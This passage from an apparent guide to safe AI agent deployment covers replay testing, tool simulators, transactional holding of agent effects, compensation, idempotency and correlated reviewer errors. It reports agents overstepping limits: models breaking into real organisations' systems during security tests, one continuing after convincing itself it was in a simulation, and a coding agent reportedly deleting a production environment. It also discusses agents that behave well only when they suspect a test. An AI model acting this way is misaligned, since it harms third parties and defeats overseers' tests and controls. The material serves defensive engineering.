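The replay caught the emergency account only because last week happened to include an administrator's monthly test of it. A randomly chosen week has about a 23% chance of including the test. One Microsoft guide recommends watching report-only results for 48 to 72 hours before switching a rule on, and a three-day window would have had a 10% chance. A longer window helps with rare but regular events, such as the quarterly accounts, but an emergency account may go unused for a year, so it has to be on the list whether or not it appears in the log.

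The company also has to look up the 46 accounts that would have needed a second proof. Six of them have no phone or other method registered, so the true number of lockouts is 43. For the 96 absent accounts, it can check the rule against the records of their laptops and phones. The agent then exempts the emergency account, the support desk renews the seven registrations and registers phones for the six, and the program runs the replay again. The contractors would still lose access. The replay can't show whether that is a mistake or the purpose of the rule, so whoever owns the contractors' access has to decide.

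### Replaying past incidents

Engineers can use the same idea to test how an agent would have handled a whole incident. They give the agent the alerts and logs from a past failure or attack, let it respond, and record the actions it requests without performing them.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) tested part of a security system this way. They used 58 days of network activity records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including labelled attacks by a team hired to test the defences. A program trained on the earlier records investigated unseen alerts from the last eight days. It caught 87% of the labelled attack events, and 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks.

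Replay suits that task because the program only chose which records to consult and when to give a verdict, and reading a record doesn't change what the attacker does next. But suppose the agent disconnects a computer four minutes into the incident. The log for the fifth minute still shows the attacker using that computer, because nobody disconnected it in the real incident. From then on, the replay no longer shows what would have happened after the agent's action. It can show that the agent asked to disconnect the only mail server, but not whether doing so would have stopped the attack.

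A few clean replays also prove little. If an agent does something destructive in one run out of a hundred, there is an 82% chance that twenty replays will all be clean. It takes about 300 clean replays to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and even those don't measure the risk of other kinds of incident. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that developers still lack practical tools for building realistic scenarios, controlling the outside services an agent depends on, checking its side effects, and replaying a failure faithfully enough to test a fix.

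### Test copies and digital twins

A test copy can respond to what the agent does. For example, if the agent disconnects a computer in the copy, the programs that relied on it fail there. A copy that runs the real software is the most faithful and the most expensive, though it usually has less data and traffic than the live system. Unlike in staged execution, nobody commits the result. A digital twin is a cheaper model of the system, kept up to date from live data, that computes how a change would spread.

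SENTINEL-RL includes a design for a twin, which Vallabhaneni and colleagues call the Response Sandbox. Before the system isolates a computer or blocks an account, the sandbox is supposed to apply the action to a lightweight model of the current network and check for knock-on failures. It would then attach an impact report to the incident record. The paper's example is a proposal to quarantine the only working DNS server, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Without it, most programs on the network couldn't find each other.

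Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose the twin but did not test it. They measured how fast the system loads data, how quickly it raises alerts, how accurately it detects attacks and how long an incident takes from alert to recommendation. The paper breaks the median response time of 6.33 seconds into six stages, none of which is the sandbox. The program they trained chooses only which records to consult and when to stop, not which containment actions to take. The check is a sensible idea, but the paper gives no evidence of how many harmful actions it would catch or how long it would take.

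### Gecko

Each of these simulators takes work to build, and most tools don't have one. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to imitate a tool from its written description. The imitation is less faithful than a good test copy, but this approach covers far more tools. *Gecko* simulated 8,578 tools for one benchmark.

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a folder called "temp" inside the documents folder and move a report into it. The agent sends its calls to Gecko instead of the real file system. Gecko first uses fixed rules to check that the tool in each call exists and that the values have the right format. A helper model then looks for errors the rules can't catch, such as "Apple Inc." in a field that needs the stock symbol AAPL. If the call is valid, a model writes a plausible response in the format the tool would use.

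Gecko also keeps a short written summary of the state, so that later responses fit earlier ones. If a cart holds three apples and the agent removes one, the summary changes to two. When the agent finishes, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the summary. In the paper's example, the agent's first attempt puts "temp" beside the documents folder rather than inside it. The judge reports what is missing, and the agent starts again from the original state. One of the two sets of experiments allows up to three retries. If an attempt succeeds, the agent does the task with the real tools, guided by the successful plan.

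Zhang and colleagues tested this on BFCLv3, a benchmark of 3,633 tasks that measures whether models call tools correctly. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.9% to 84.6%, and GPT-5.5's from 75.6% to 81.1%. On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o improved from 54.2% to 60.7%, but the much stronger GPT-5.5 improved only from 85.5% to 87.9%. The airline half of that benchmark has 50 tasks, each run four times, so GPT-5.5's gain there from 86% to 88% is only four runs out of 200, which could be chance. But every model tested improved overall on both benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

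Retries add little cost compared with a $15 human review. On a set of simple tasks, allowing three retries raised the average cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents and the time from 7.5 to 18 seconds.

Most of Gecko's benefit comes from its judge. On the multi-step tasks in BFCLv3, Gecko raised GPT-4o's score from 61% to 72%, but only to 61.5% without the judge. Working from simulated responses, the judge recognised 91.3% of the successful plans and 87.5% of the failed ones, so it passed one failed plan in eight. If 61% of an agent's first plans are right, about 8% of those the judge passes would still be wrong. The checks on individual calls caught every formatting error but only 63% to 71% of the values that had the right format and the wrong meaning. A wrong supplier account would be an error of the second kind.

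Zhang and colleagues designed Gecko to make agents more successful, and they didn't measure whether it prevents damage. It would need two changes before it could serve as a gate. If every simulated attempt fails, the agent still uses the real tools, but without guidance, so a company that wants a control should stop the task after repeated failures. If an attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't have to follow the plan that passed, so the company should also block any real call that isn't in the approved plan.

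### Where simulations depart from reality

A simulator can only include dependencies that someone recorded or that appear in a log. A 30-day replay will probably miss a tax program that signs in once a quarter, so longer logs help. Google's simulator returns an unknown result when, for example, whoever runs it isn't allowed to view a group's members. Treating unknown results as failures also helps. Narrow permissions make an agent safer but also make its simulations less complete, so the simulation should run under a separate account that can read widely and change nothing, with only the report going back to the agent.

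Engineers can check changes to computer networks thoroughly, using mature methods for working out from the configuration whether a change would cut off part of a network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as a useful constraint on agents. Agents don't have a long record of using them, and the survey found that the evidence on agents is fairly strong for looking things up and diagnosing faults but much less complete for changing configurations.

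A company can simulate its own ledger, but it can't simulate how outside parties will act, such as a bank that holds a payment for a fraud check or a supplier who never returns money paid by mistake. Some payment companies offer a test version of their service that shows whether they would accept a request's format, but not whether the account belongs to the supplier. To check that, someone has to call the supplier on a known phone number. For payments, simulation is therefore most useful for catching internal errors, such as a duplicate invoice or a total over a spending limit.

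A language model that imitates a tool will also invent plausible facts. If the agent asks for available flights, the model may return one that doesn't exist, and the agent's plan will then depend on it. Zhang and colleagues say that Gecko isn't suited to tools that rely on hidden or fast-changing data. Their remedy is to let the agent use the real tools for reading and to simulate only those that change something, as they did in the airline and shop tests. This works as long as the tools used for reading don't change anything. It also puts real customer data into the simulation, so the agent must have no way to send that data out.

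### Test environments that reached real organisations

A simulation protects real systems only if it is isolated from them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran it.

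Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Only six runs were involved, but the earliest was in April and nobody had noticed for months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That reading serves its interests, but the open connection was an operational mistake, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to find it sooner.

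Isolation therefore needs its own test before each session. A program inside the environment should try to contact an outside address and a production system, and the session should start only if both attempts fail. The network should block these connections at a point the agent can't alter, and the environment should contain no credentials that, like the PocketOS token, work elsewhere.

The incidents are also relevant to whether an agent's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in real use. One model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote in its reasoning that its next action would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. Another model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while a third recognised that it was in a real system and continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but at least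 for Mythos 5, believing it was in a test seems to have removed a reason to stop. The opposite problem would be worse for a company that relies on simulation, because an agent that is careful only when it suspects a test would pass every simulation and then misbehave in production. The incidents neither demonstrate this problem nor rule it out.

The best safeguard against an agent that acts differently when it suspects a test is to approve the exact request rather than the agent. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply that file, so the agent can't change the request after the simulation, although the plan could still cause harm that the simulation missed. This works when the whole change can be written down in advance. In a longer task, each step depends on the real result of the one before, so nobody knows exactly what to approve until the agent has done the work.

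## Executing a change while holding back its effects

When nobody can write a change down in advance, a company can let the agent do the whole task while other software holds back the effects, and then judge the finished result. Databases have long worked this way. Suppose a bank's database moves €100 between two accounts. It has to lower one balance and raise the other, and a crash between the two edits would lose the money. The database groups both edits into a transaction and hides them from other users until it commits them together. If anything goes wrong before then, it discards both.

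A database can hold back a change's effects because it controls all the data involved. An agent also sends messages and calls other companies' services, which act as soon as a request arrives. Software that holds back an agent's effects therefore needs both a private copy for local edits and a queue for outgoing messages and requests.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both methods. It sits between the agent and its tools and treats everything the agent does for one task as a single transaction. It runs the agent's commands and keeps the results private, whereas a simulator only predicts what a change would do.

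Cordon intercepts each tool call the agent requests and attaches it to the task's transaction. File edits, deletions and some configuration changes go into "shadow state", a private version of the workspace. The agent then reads from this version, so it sees its own edits while everyone else sees the originals. Shell commands run in a temporary copy of the workspace, without network access by default. Messages and requests to other services go into an outbox, which records each item's destination, its content and whether Cordon has released it.

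Cordon also records which results led to each effect. It labels every file the agent reads, every command's output and every summary the agent writes, and notes which earlier results went into each. The record shows, for example, that a message came from a summary, which came from a log file.

At the end of the task, Cordon checks the edits, the outbox and the record together against a set of rules. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and another forbids using untrusted material as the reason for a sensitive edit. If the task passes, Cordon copies the edits into the real workspace and releases the outbox; otherwise it discards both. Cordon can also hold an item until a person approves it.

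Chen and colleagues write the commit condition as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E its external effects, W its writes and D its deletions. Cₜ combines what the user wants, what the agent may do and what company policy allows at time t. A task can commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore everything the task wrote or deleted. If someone withdraws a permission the task needs while the agent is working, the task fails the check, even if the agent was allowed to make each call when it made it.

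A task is "valid" if it breaks none of the rules, so a payment to the wrong supplier is valid unless someone has written a rule that detects it.

### A leak that no single call reveals

In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, runs a command to summarise the errors, writes a note about the fix, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each request is reasonable, so a program that checks calls one at a time would allow all four. A filter on outgoing messages could search for the key, but would miss it if the summary encoded or split it.

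When the agent reads the log, Cordon labels it as containing a secret. It then labels the summary as derived from the log, and at the end of the task it finds the path from the log through the summary to Slack. The message is still in the outbox, so Cordon can stop it. Cordon might also hold a harmless message, because a summary that left out the secret would still be derived from the log.

Other cases depend on what a command does when it runs. In one, a setup note tells the agent to run a routine-looking helper program, which adds data to a computer's settings for SSH, a common way of logging in to a machine remotely. The request names only the helper, but Cordon runs it in the private copy, detects the edit to the settings and blocks it.

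### The 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. All 45 effects committed when the agent ran without protection, while Cordon stopped them all. The researchers also wrote adapters modelled on nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 of the effects, missed 26 and detected 5 only after they had committed.

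The same people built Cordon, the tasks and the adapters, and the tasks test the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover. The test ran each kind of defence alone on only five of the tasks, whereas a company would normally combine several defences. Every run used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none of the five families of risk involved payments. Even if the tasks were a random sample of risky work, 45 successes out of 45 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The test shows that checking a whole task can reveal harm that checking each call separately would miss, but it is a poor guide to how much safer a company would be with Cordon than with the defences it already has.

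Cordon added moderate overhead. Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without it and 31.4 seconds with it under a policy of approving every request. Under a policy of rejecting risky requests, the average was 23.6 seconds because Cordon cut those tasks short. The approve-everything policy produced 45 approval requests, an average of one per task. The extra 5.8 seconds leaves no time for a person to study the request, so a real review would add much more. Chen and colleagues also ran parts of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, where Cordon did not lower the agent's success rate. They report no approval counts for those tasks, so it is unclear how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work.

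In a separate test, the researchers made one step of an agent's task fail, undid that step, and checked whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with three ways of restoring an earlier version in Git.

| Method | Time to undo | Time for the whole recovery | Differences left in the files | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
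| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The times and differences are medians. Cordon undoes a step faster because it does most of its bookkeeping beforehand, but that bookkeeping makes the recovery as a whole slower. Accuracy matters more than a difference of a tenth of a second. The simpler Git commands left untracked files behind, and even the most thorough one didn't restore changed file permissions.

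### Effects that escape the queue

Like a policy engine, Cordon can control only the calls that pass through it. It either rejects tools whose effects it can't identify or records that they crossed the boundary. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) requires every route to a controlled effect to end at a program that the controlling service runs. It also counts a read as an effect if the request discloses data to another company.

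Cordon's default network block would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway. But a company that hosts its software on Railway might well allow connections to it, and the block would then not help.

A call that does pass through can still take effect too early if someone misclassifies it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that sorts effects into three classes. It holds back effects that it can delay, such as edits in memory. It lets reversible ones happen immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, and it holds irreversible ones until commit. In a test with 500 tasks that failed before they should have sent an email, Atomix sent no emails. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 went out.

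Tools rarely come with enough information to classify them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools published for MCP. MCP's hints don't show whether a change is compensable, and they can't fully express whether software can hold back a call or find out later if it took effect. Someone has to establish these facts for each tool, and an error leaves a gap that nobody notices until a task fails.

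Some effects can't be held back until the end of a task because the agent needs their results to continue. An agent negotiating a price, for example, has to send an offer before it can learn the supplier's answer. If the offer is held in a queue, the agent gets only a message such as "queued" and has to stop there. The task then splits into several transactions, each with its own commit, and the check at the end of the second comes too late to block what the first one sent.

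The all-or-nothing property also ends when the software starts sending what is in the outbox. If a task has two emails waiting, the software sends them one after the other, and a failure in between leaves only the first delivered. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software on the sender's side can't prevent this. Only the receiving services could, by agreeing to hold both emails until each was ready.

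### Services that can hold a change themselves

Some services already let users prepare a change before it takes full effect. When a customer pays by card, the seller can first request an authorisation, which reserves the money, and collect it later in a separate step called capture. If an agent takes an order and then finds the goods are out of stock, the seller cancels the authorisation and has nothing to refund. The customer can't spend the money while it is reserved, and the reservation eventually expires. Because the seller controls the capture, this gives more protection to a shop whose agent charges customers than to a company whose agent pays suppliers. The closest equivalent for a supplier payment is a transfer that the agent prepares in the bank's system and a person releases.

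A database branch is a private version of a database that shares all unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. Creating one is quick even when the database is large. An agent can restructure the customer table on a branch, and the company can inspect the result before changing the live table. The branch contains real customer data, so it needs the same protection as the original. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services in general should offer branches that take few resources to create, keep an agent's writes tentative until someone confirms them, and report conflicts when branches merge. These are proposals, and most services were built for people who make few requests and intend them to take effect.

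A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Unlike a branch, it lets the agent's change take effect on the real system, but the company can restore the saved copy if the change was bad.

Soft deletion also acts after the commit. The service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a retention period, which Railway now sets at 48 hours. This protects the data but does not prevent an outage, because customers still lose access at once. Soft deletion fails if the agent is allowed to skip the retention period or permanently erase data that is already soft-deleted, so those permissions belong in the strictest risk tier. When someone asks for their personal data to be erased, the retention period delays the erasure.

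### When the third step fails

If a company can't hold an effect back, it has to compensate for that effect when something later goes wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies an old database method, the saga, to agents. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each one with an action that offsets it. If a step fails, the software runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps, usually starting with the most recent.

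Suppose an agent is ordering machine parts from a new supplier. It opens an account for the supplier in the company's purchasing portal, pays a €5,000 deposit, and then tries to place the order. The order fails because the supplier no longer makes the parts.

| Step | Compensation | What the company can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a portal account | Close the account | Secrecy of anything the supplier downloaded |
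| 2. Pay a €5,000 deposit | Supplier refunds €4,900 after ten days | The €100 fee and ten days' use of the money |
| 3. Place the order (fails) | None needed | Nothing |

The software requests the refund before closing the account, since the supplier may need the account to send the refund. Both actions succeed, but the company is still not back where it began. The supplier may also have turned away another customer to make room for this order. Trofimov and Novikov call this a phantom compensation, meaning that the company has offset its own action but someone else's reaction to it remains.

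The agent could have avoided most of the loss by reserving the part first and paying only after every other step had succeeded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) recommends classifying each action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for non-compensable actions. The deposit here is partly compensable. Tallam also treats permission to take an action as including permission to compensate for it. This seems sensible, because a refund request that waits a week for separate approval may arrive after the supplier has spent the money.

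The compensation needs exact details, such as the payment's reference number, so the software should save them when it takes the original step. *RAC* warns against asking a language model to work them out afterwards, because the model may invent them.

No compensating action can undo a sent email. In Mohammadi and colleagues' test, a system that relied only on compensation sent 400 of the 500 emails that Atomix held back. Two other methods that delayed the emails also sent none, so the benefit comes from the delay and isn't specific to Atomix. Atomix did need less code than they did for each new tool. Mohammadi and colleagues built their own versions of the competing methods for the comparison.

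### Sending twice after a crash

Suppose the outbox releases a payment and the computer crashes before it can record the bank's reply. After the restart, the software has a record of the attempt but not of its outcome. Paying again could pay the supplier twice, assuming the payment succeeded could leave the supplier unpaid, and requesting a refund as a precaution could claim back money that was never sent.

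Changing the order of acting and recording doesn't solve this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, built 96 small workflows that each made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and forced a failure between the action and the record of it. They counted a recovery as failed if it repeated an action that had happened or skipped one that hadn't. 90 recoveries failed when the agent acted first, and 93 failed when it recorded first.

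The solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one payment. The software creates and saves the key before the first attempt. The receiving system stores the key with the outcome, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) adds two requirements. The receiver has to save the key and carry out the change in the same transaction, because otherwise a crash could leave one done without the other. It also has to reject a request that reuses a known key with different content.

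The second requirement is especially relevant to agents. A conventional program that restarts usually sends the same request again, but a language model may plan the payment again and write a slightly different request. If it also creates a new key, the receiver treats the two requests as separate payments and makes both. The surrounding software, not the model, should therefore derive the key from the task and the step.

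Not every service accepts such keys. When one doesn't, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the workflow stop and ask a person to compare its records with the outside system's. Cordon doesn't resend an item unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Trofimov and Novikov, who compared agent systems from their published descriptions, credit Cordon with only partial protection against duplicates, because that protection depends on the tools supporting it.

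### Changes made in the meantime

A private copy becomes outdated while the agent works on it. Suppose that at 9:00 an agent copies the list of people who may open the payroll files and spends an hour tidying it. At 9:30 an administrator removes a newly dismissed employee from the live list. At 10:00 the agent's version passes every check and replaces the live list, which restores the employee's access.

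To prevent this, the software can record what each task read and block the commit if any of it has changed since. Atomix does this and then runs the outdated task again. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with four agents working on the same shop orders, where some tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its delivery address. The agents produced about five contradictory results per run when the software locked an order only during each call, and none in 100 runs with Atomix.

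But Atomix detects only changes that go through it, and the administrator at 9:30 would have used the ordinary settings page. The access system itself therefore has to compare versions and refuse an edit based on an old one. *Tracking State Footprints* calls for outside services to support this kind of conditional write.

A company can also merge the two versions, but nobody has checked the merged list, so it has to go through validation again. The longer a task holds back its effects, the more often such conflicts occur. Dividing long tasks into shorter transactions reduces the problem, but each check then covers less of the task.

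### Returning an agent to an earlier point

Snapshots can also cover the agent itself. If an agent fails in the third hour of a task, its operators may prefer to restore it to its state at the second hour rather than start again. Wu and colleagues found that agent systems differ in what they save. Some save the conversation and the list of completed steps, some save the project's files, and some save the whole machine, including running programs, but none saves the state of anything outside the machine.

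Wu and colleagues identify five ways a correctly restored agent can be inconsistent with its surroundings. They looked for all five in 1,735 runs across five agent systems, restoring each run to one randomly chosen snapshot.

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot left out something the agent needs | A file returns to an unchecked version, but the note that it passed its check survives | 67% |
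| The snapshot combines different moments | The test result dates from after a repair and the code from before it | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11% |
| The agent's second attempt turns out differently | A test that samples at random misses the fault it found the first time | 68% |
| The agent forgets an effect that persists | It creates a second login credential and never revokes the first | 2% |

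Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so these figures don't mean that two in three restorations cause damage. AI agents did most of the analysis, although a manual check matched nearly all of it. The 2% is low because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services. An agent that pays invoices would face that problem much more often.

Saving the whole machine eliminated the first two problems in these runs, but it can't eliminate the others because they come from the outside world or from the agent's own unpredictability. Before a restored agent continues, its operators should therefore discard earlier test results and approvals, reread outside data, and compare the outbox with what the receiving services have recorded. The same applies when software restores an agent automatically, for example after a rollout goes badly.

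### Parallax and the claim that nothing need be irreversible

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes an agent design based on the principle that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves a copy, which the user can restore with a command. Fokou excludes sent emails and calls to other companies' services from this principle, and recommends human approval for those that can't be reversed.

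What the claim covers depends on what counts as the system's own domain. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which includes only state that the system alone can modify and that it can restore. A company may fully control its customer database, but customers and other programs write to it all day, so restoring an old copy would erase their newer entries, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. Under the stricter definition, the claim doesn't cover that database.

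Chronicle can undo a change only while it still has the snapshot. By default, it keeps up to 100 snapshots for 30 days. If it deletes the oldest when it reaches that limit, an agent that overwrites 101 files in an afternoon makes the first change permanent. Chronicle also has to detect that an action is destructive. Fokou acknowledges that the validator doesn't read the contents of scripts, so a script that deletes files might run without Chronicle saving them first.

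In Fokou's tests, the system in its default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 harmful requests, but the tests didn't measure whether Chronicle could restore what the rest had damaged.

The principle is still a useful design rule, because saving a copy before each edit takes few resources and makes many mistakes recoverable. The claim holds for files that only the agent edits, while the copies exist.

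## Checking a change independently of the agent that proposed it

A simulation report or a set of held-back edits helps only if the reviewer can notice the agent's mistakes. An agent that misread an invoice will usually judge its own payment correct, because it checks the payment against the same misreading. The check therefore has to come from a person or program whose information, incentives and likely errors are independent of the agent's.

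A checker has independent information if it gets its facts from somewhere other than the agent. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice can't tell whether the summary is accurate. A checker has independent incentives if it gains nothing from approving the change, unlike an engineer whose project launches as soon as the change goes through. A checker has independent errors if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent, and this is the hardest kind of independence to see from outside. Two honest accountants who learned from the same faulty manual can both work from the original documents and still approve each other's mistakes.

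### Separation of duties

Companies have long divided sensitive work so that one person prepares a change and another approves it, a rule known as separation of duties. A bookkeeper who wants to pay a friend's fake invoice then needs an accomplice, and the approver has a chance to catch honest mistakes. NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, includes the rule.

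With agents, it is easy to follow the rule formally without achieving real separation. If an employee tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, the same person has directed and approved the work. If an agent starts a second agent and asks it for approval, no other person has been involved. Trust can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, so an attacker who controls that agent can mislead the others. Real separation requires an approval credential that the preparing agent can't access.

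Amazon added a check by a second person after the disruption of December 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes an interruption of about 13 hours to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never released its internal report.

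Amazon disputes the account and blames a misconfigured role. It says no customers asked about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the change that caused the interruption or the tool that made it, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

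Kiro's default doesn't separate duties, though, because the approval request goes to the developer who gave Kiro the task. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, which brings in a second person, but it doesn't explain whether that person reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. If colleagues review only the decision to grant access, a developer who has it could still approve an agent's deletion alone.

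### Three approvals at Citibank

Having a second or even a third person check a change is not always enough. In 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon for a group of lenders. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them more than $900 million of its own money, because it also repaid the entire principal.

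Three people had approved Citibank's payment. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver gives it a final review. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the whole loan as paid off and direct the principal to an internal account. The software, however, sent every payment out as a wire transfer unless someone overrode that default. Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* recounts that staff had to set three fields under the manual to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three reviewers believed that one was enough.

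The procedure separated duties, but the reviewers shared a false belief about the software. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would have approved the payment too. A program that compared the total of the outgoing transfers with the interest due would have shown that the total was more than 100 times too large.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate. In February 2021 a court let them keep the money, partly because the payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny and so gave no sign of a mistake. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. The judges pointed out that the debt was not due for another three years, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Citibank could not reverse the payment on its own and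 had spent two years in dispute over it.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. When ρ is zero, one checker's miss says nothing about the other's. When ρ is one, they always miss the same faults and the second check is worthless. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The extra checker then catches only 45% of the faults that got past the other, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

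That difference can decide whether a second review is worth paying for. In the earlier example, an irreversible change had an expected loss of $200 and a review cost $15. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors reduces the expected loss to $20. An independent second reviewer would prevent $18 of that for another $15, which is just worthwhile. If ρ is 0.5, the second reviewer would prevent only $9, which is less than the review costs.

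The shortfall grows as a company adds checks. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a case where half of an agent's answers are right, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, no check rejects a right one, and the correlation is 0.3. After five checks, someone who assumed independence would expect 99.8% of the surviving answers to be right. The true figure is 95.3%, so there are about twenty times as many errors as expected. The wrong answers that reach the fifth check have already passed four similar ones, so they are more likely than the average wrong answer to pass another.

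Some errors may fool every checker of a given kind. By Han's formula, if 5% of the wrong answers in this example were such errors, no number of checks could raise reliability above 95.2%. Real checkers also reject some correct work, and Han shows that extra checks can eventually remove good answers faster than bad ones. These mathematical results imply that a company should estimate a checker's miss rate on mistakes its agents have actually made, because a checker that easily spots planted errors may still miss the kind the company's agents tend to make.

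### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often on that set. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewing model from another supplier may therefore help less than a company expects.

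Later studies turned such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong.

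Other tasks give similar results. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that they couldn't look up. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so thirty estimates were only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

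These results all come from questions with short answers, and several of the models are small or no longer current, so they don't provide a value of ρ for judging a database migration. If Kohli's 0.391 applied, two checkers that each missed 10% of faults would both miss 4.5% of them, compared with 1% if the checkers were independent.

### Agents that approve one another

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the closest test of agents as reviewers. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote code for projects drawn from real software. Each model then reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work without knowing who had written them. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same author.

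Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. As a gate, a lenient reviewer would let most faults through, and a strict one would block about half of the good changes. Having several agents approve a moderate-stakes action, as the six agencies advise, therefore offers much less protection than one might expect from the number of approvals.

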